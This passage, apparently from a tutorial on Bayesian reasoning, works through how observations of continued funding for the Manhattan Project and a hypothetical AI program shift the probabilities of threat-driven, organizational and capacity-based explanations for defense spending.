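| Capacity | 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 37% |

The products add up to 0.57, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the threat explanation falls by about half. But the observation does little to distinguish the organizational explanation from the capacity explanation, because a country that is still rich would probably keep spending under either.

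The result also depends on whether there is another threat. In late 1944 the German danger had faded, but the war with Japan continued. If a second enemy raised the chance of steady spending under the threat explanation from 30 to 70 percent, observing steady spending would lower the probability of that explanation only from 40 to 38 percent. The Manhattan Project's survival is therefore weak evidence of momentum, even though momentum was probably present.

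The analyst needs a different kind of observation to separate organizations from capacity. Suppose Congress then cuts the whole defense budget sharply, but the AI program keeps all its money. The analyst might give this a 50 percent chance if organizations are the main driver, 20 percent if threats are, and 10 percent if capacity is. Applying the rule again raises the probability that organizations are the main driver to 73 percent and leaves threats at 15 percent and capacity at 13. An analyst who started out 70 percent sure that threats were the main driver, with the rest split evenly between the other two, would end up at 37 percent for threats and 53 percent for organizations.
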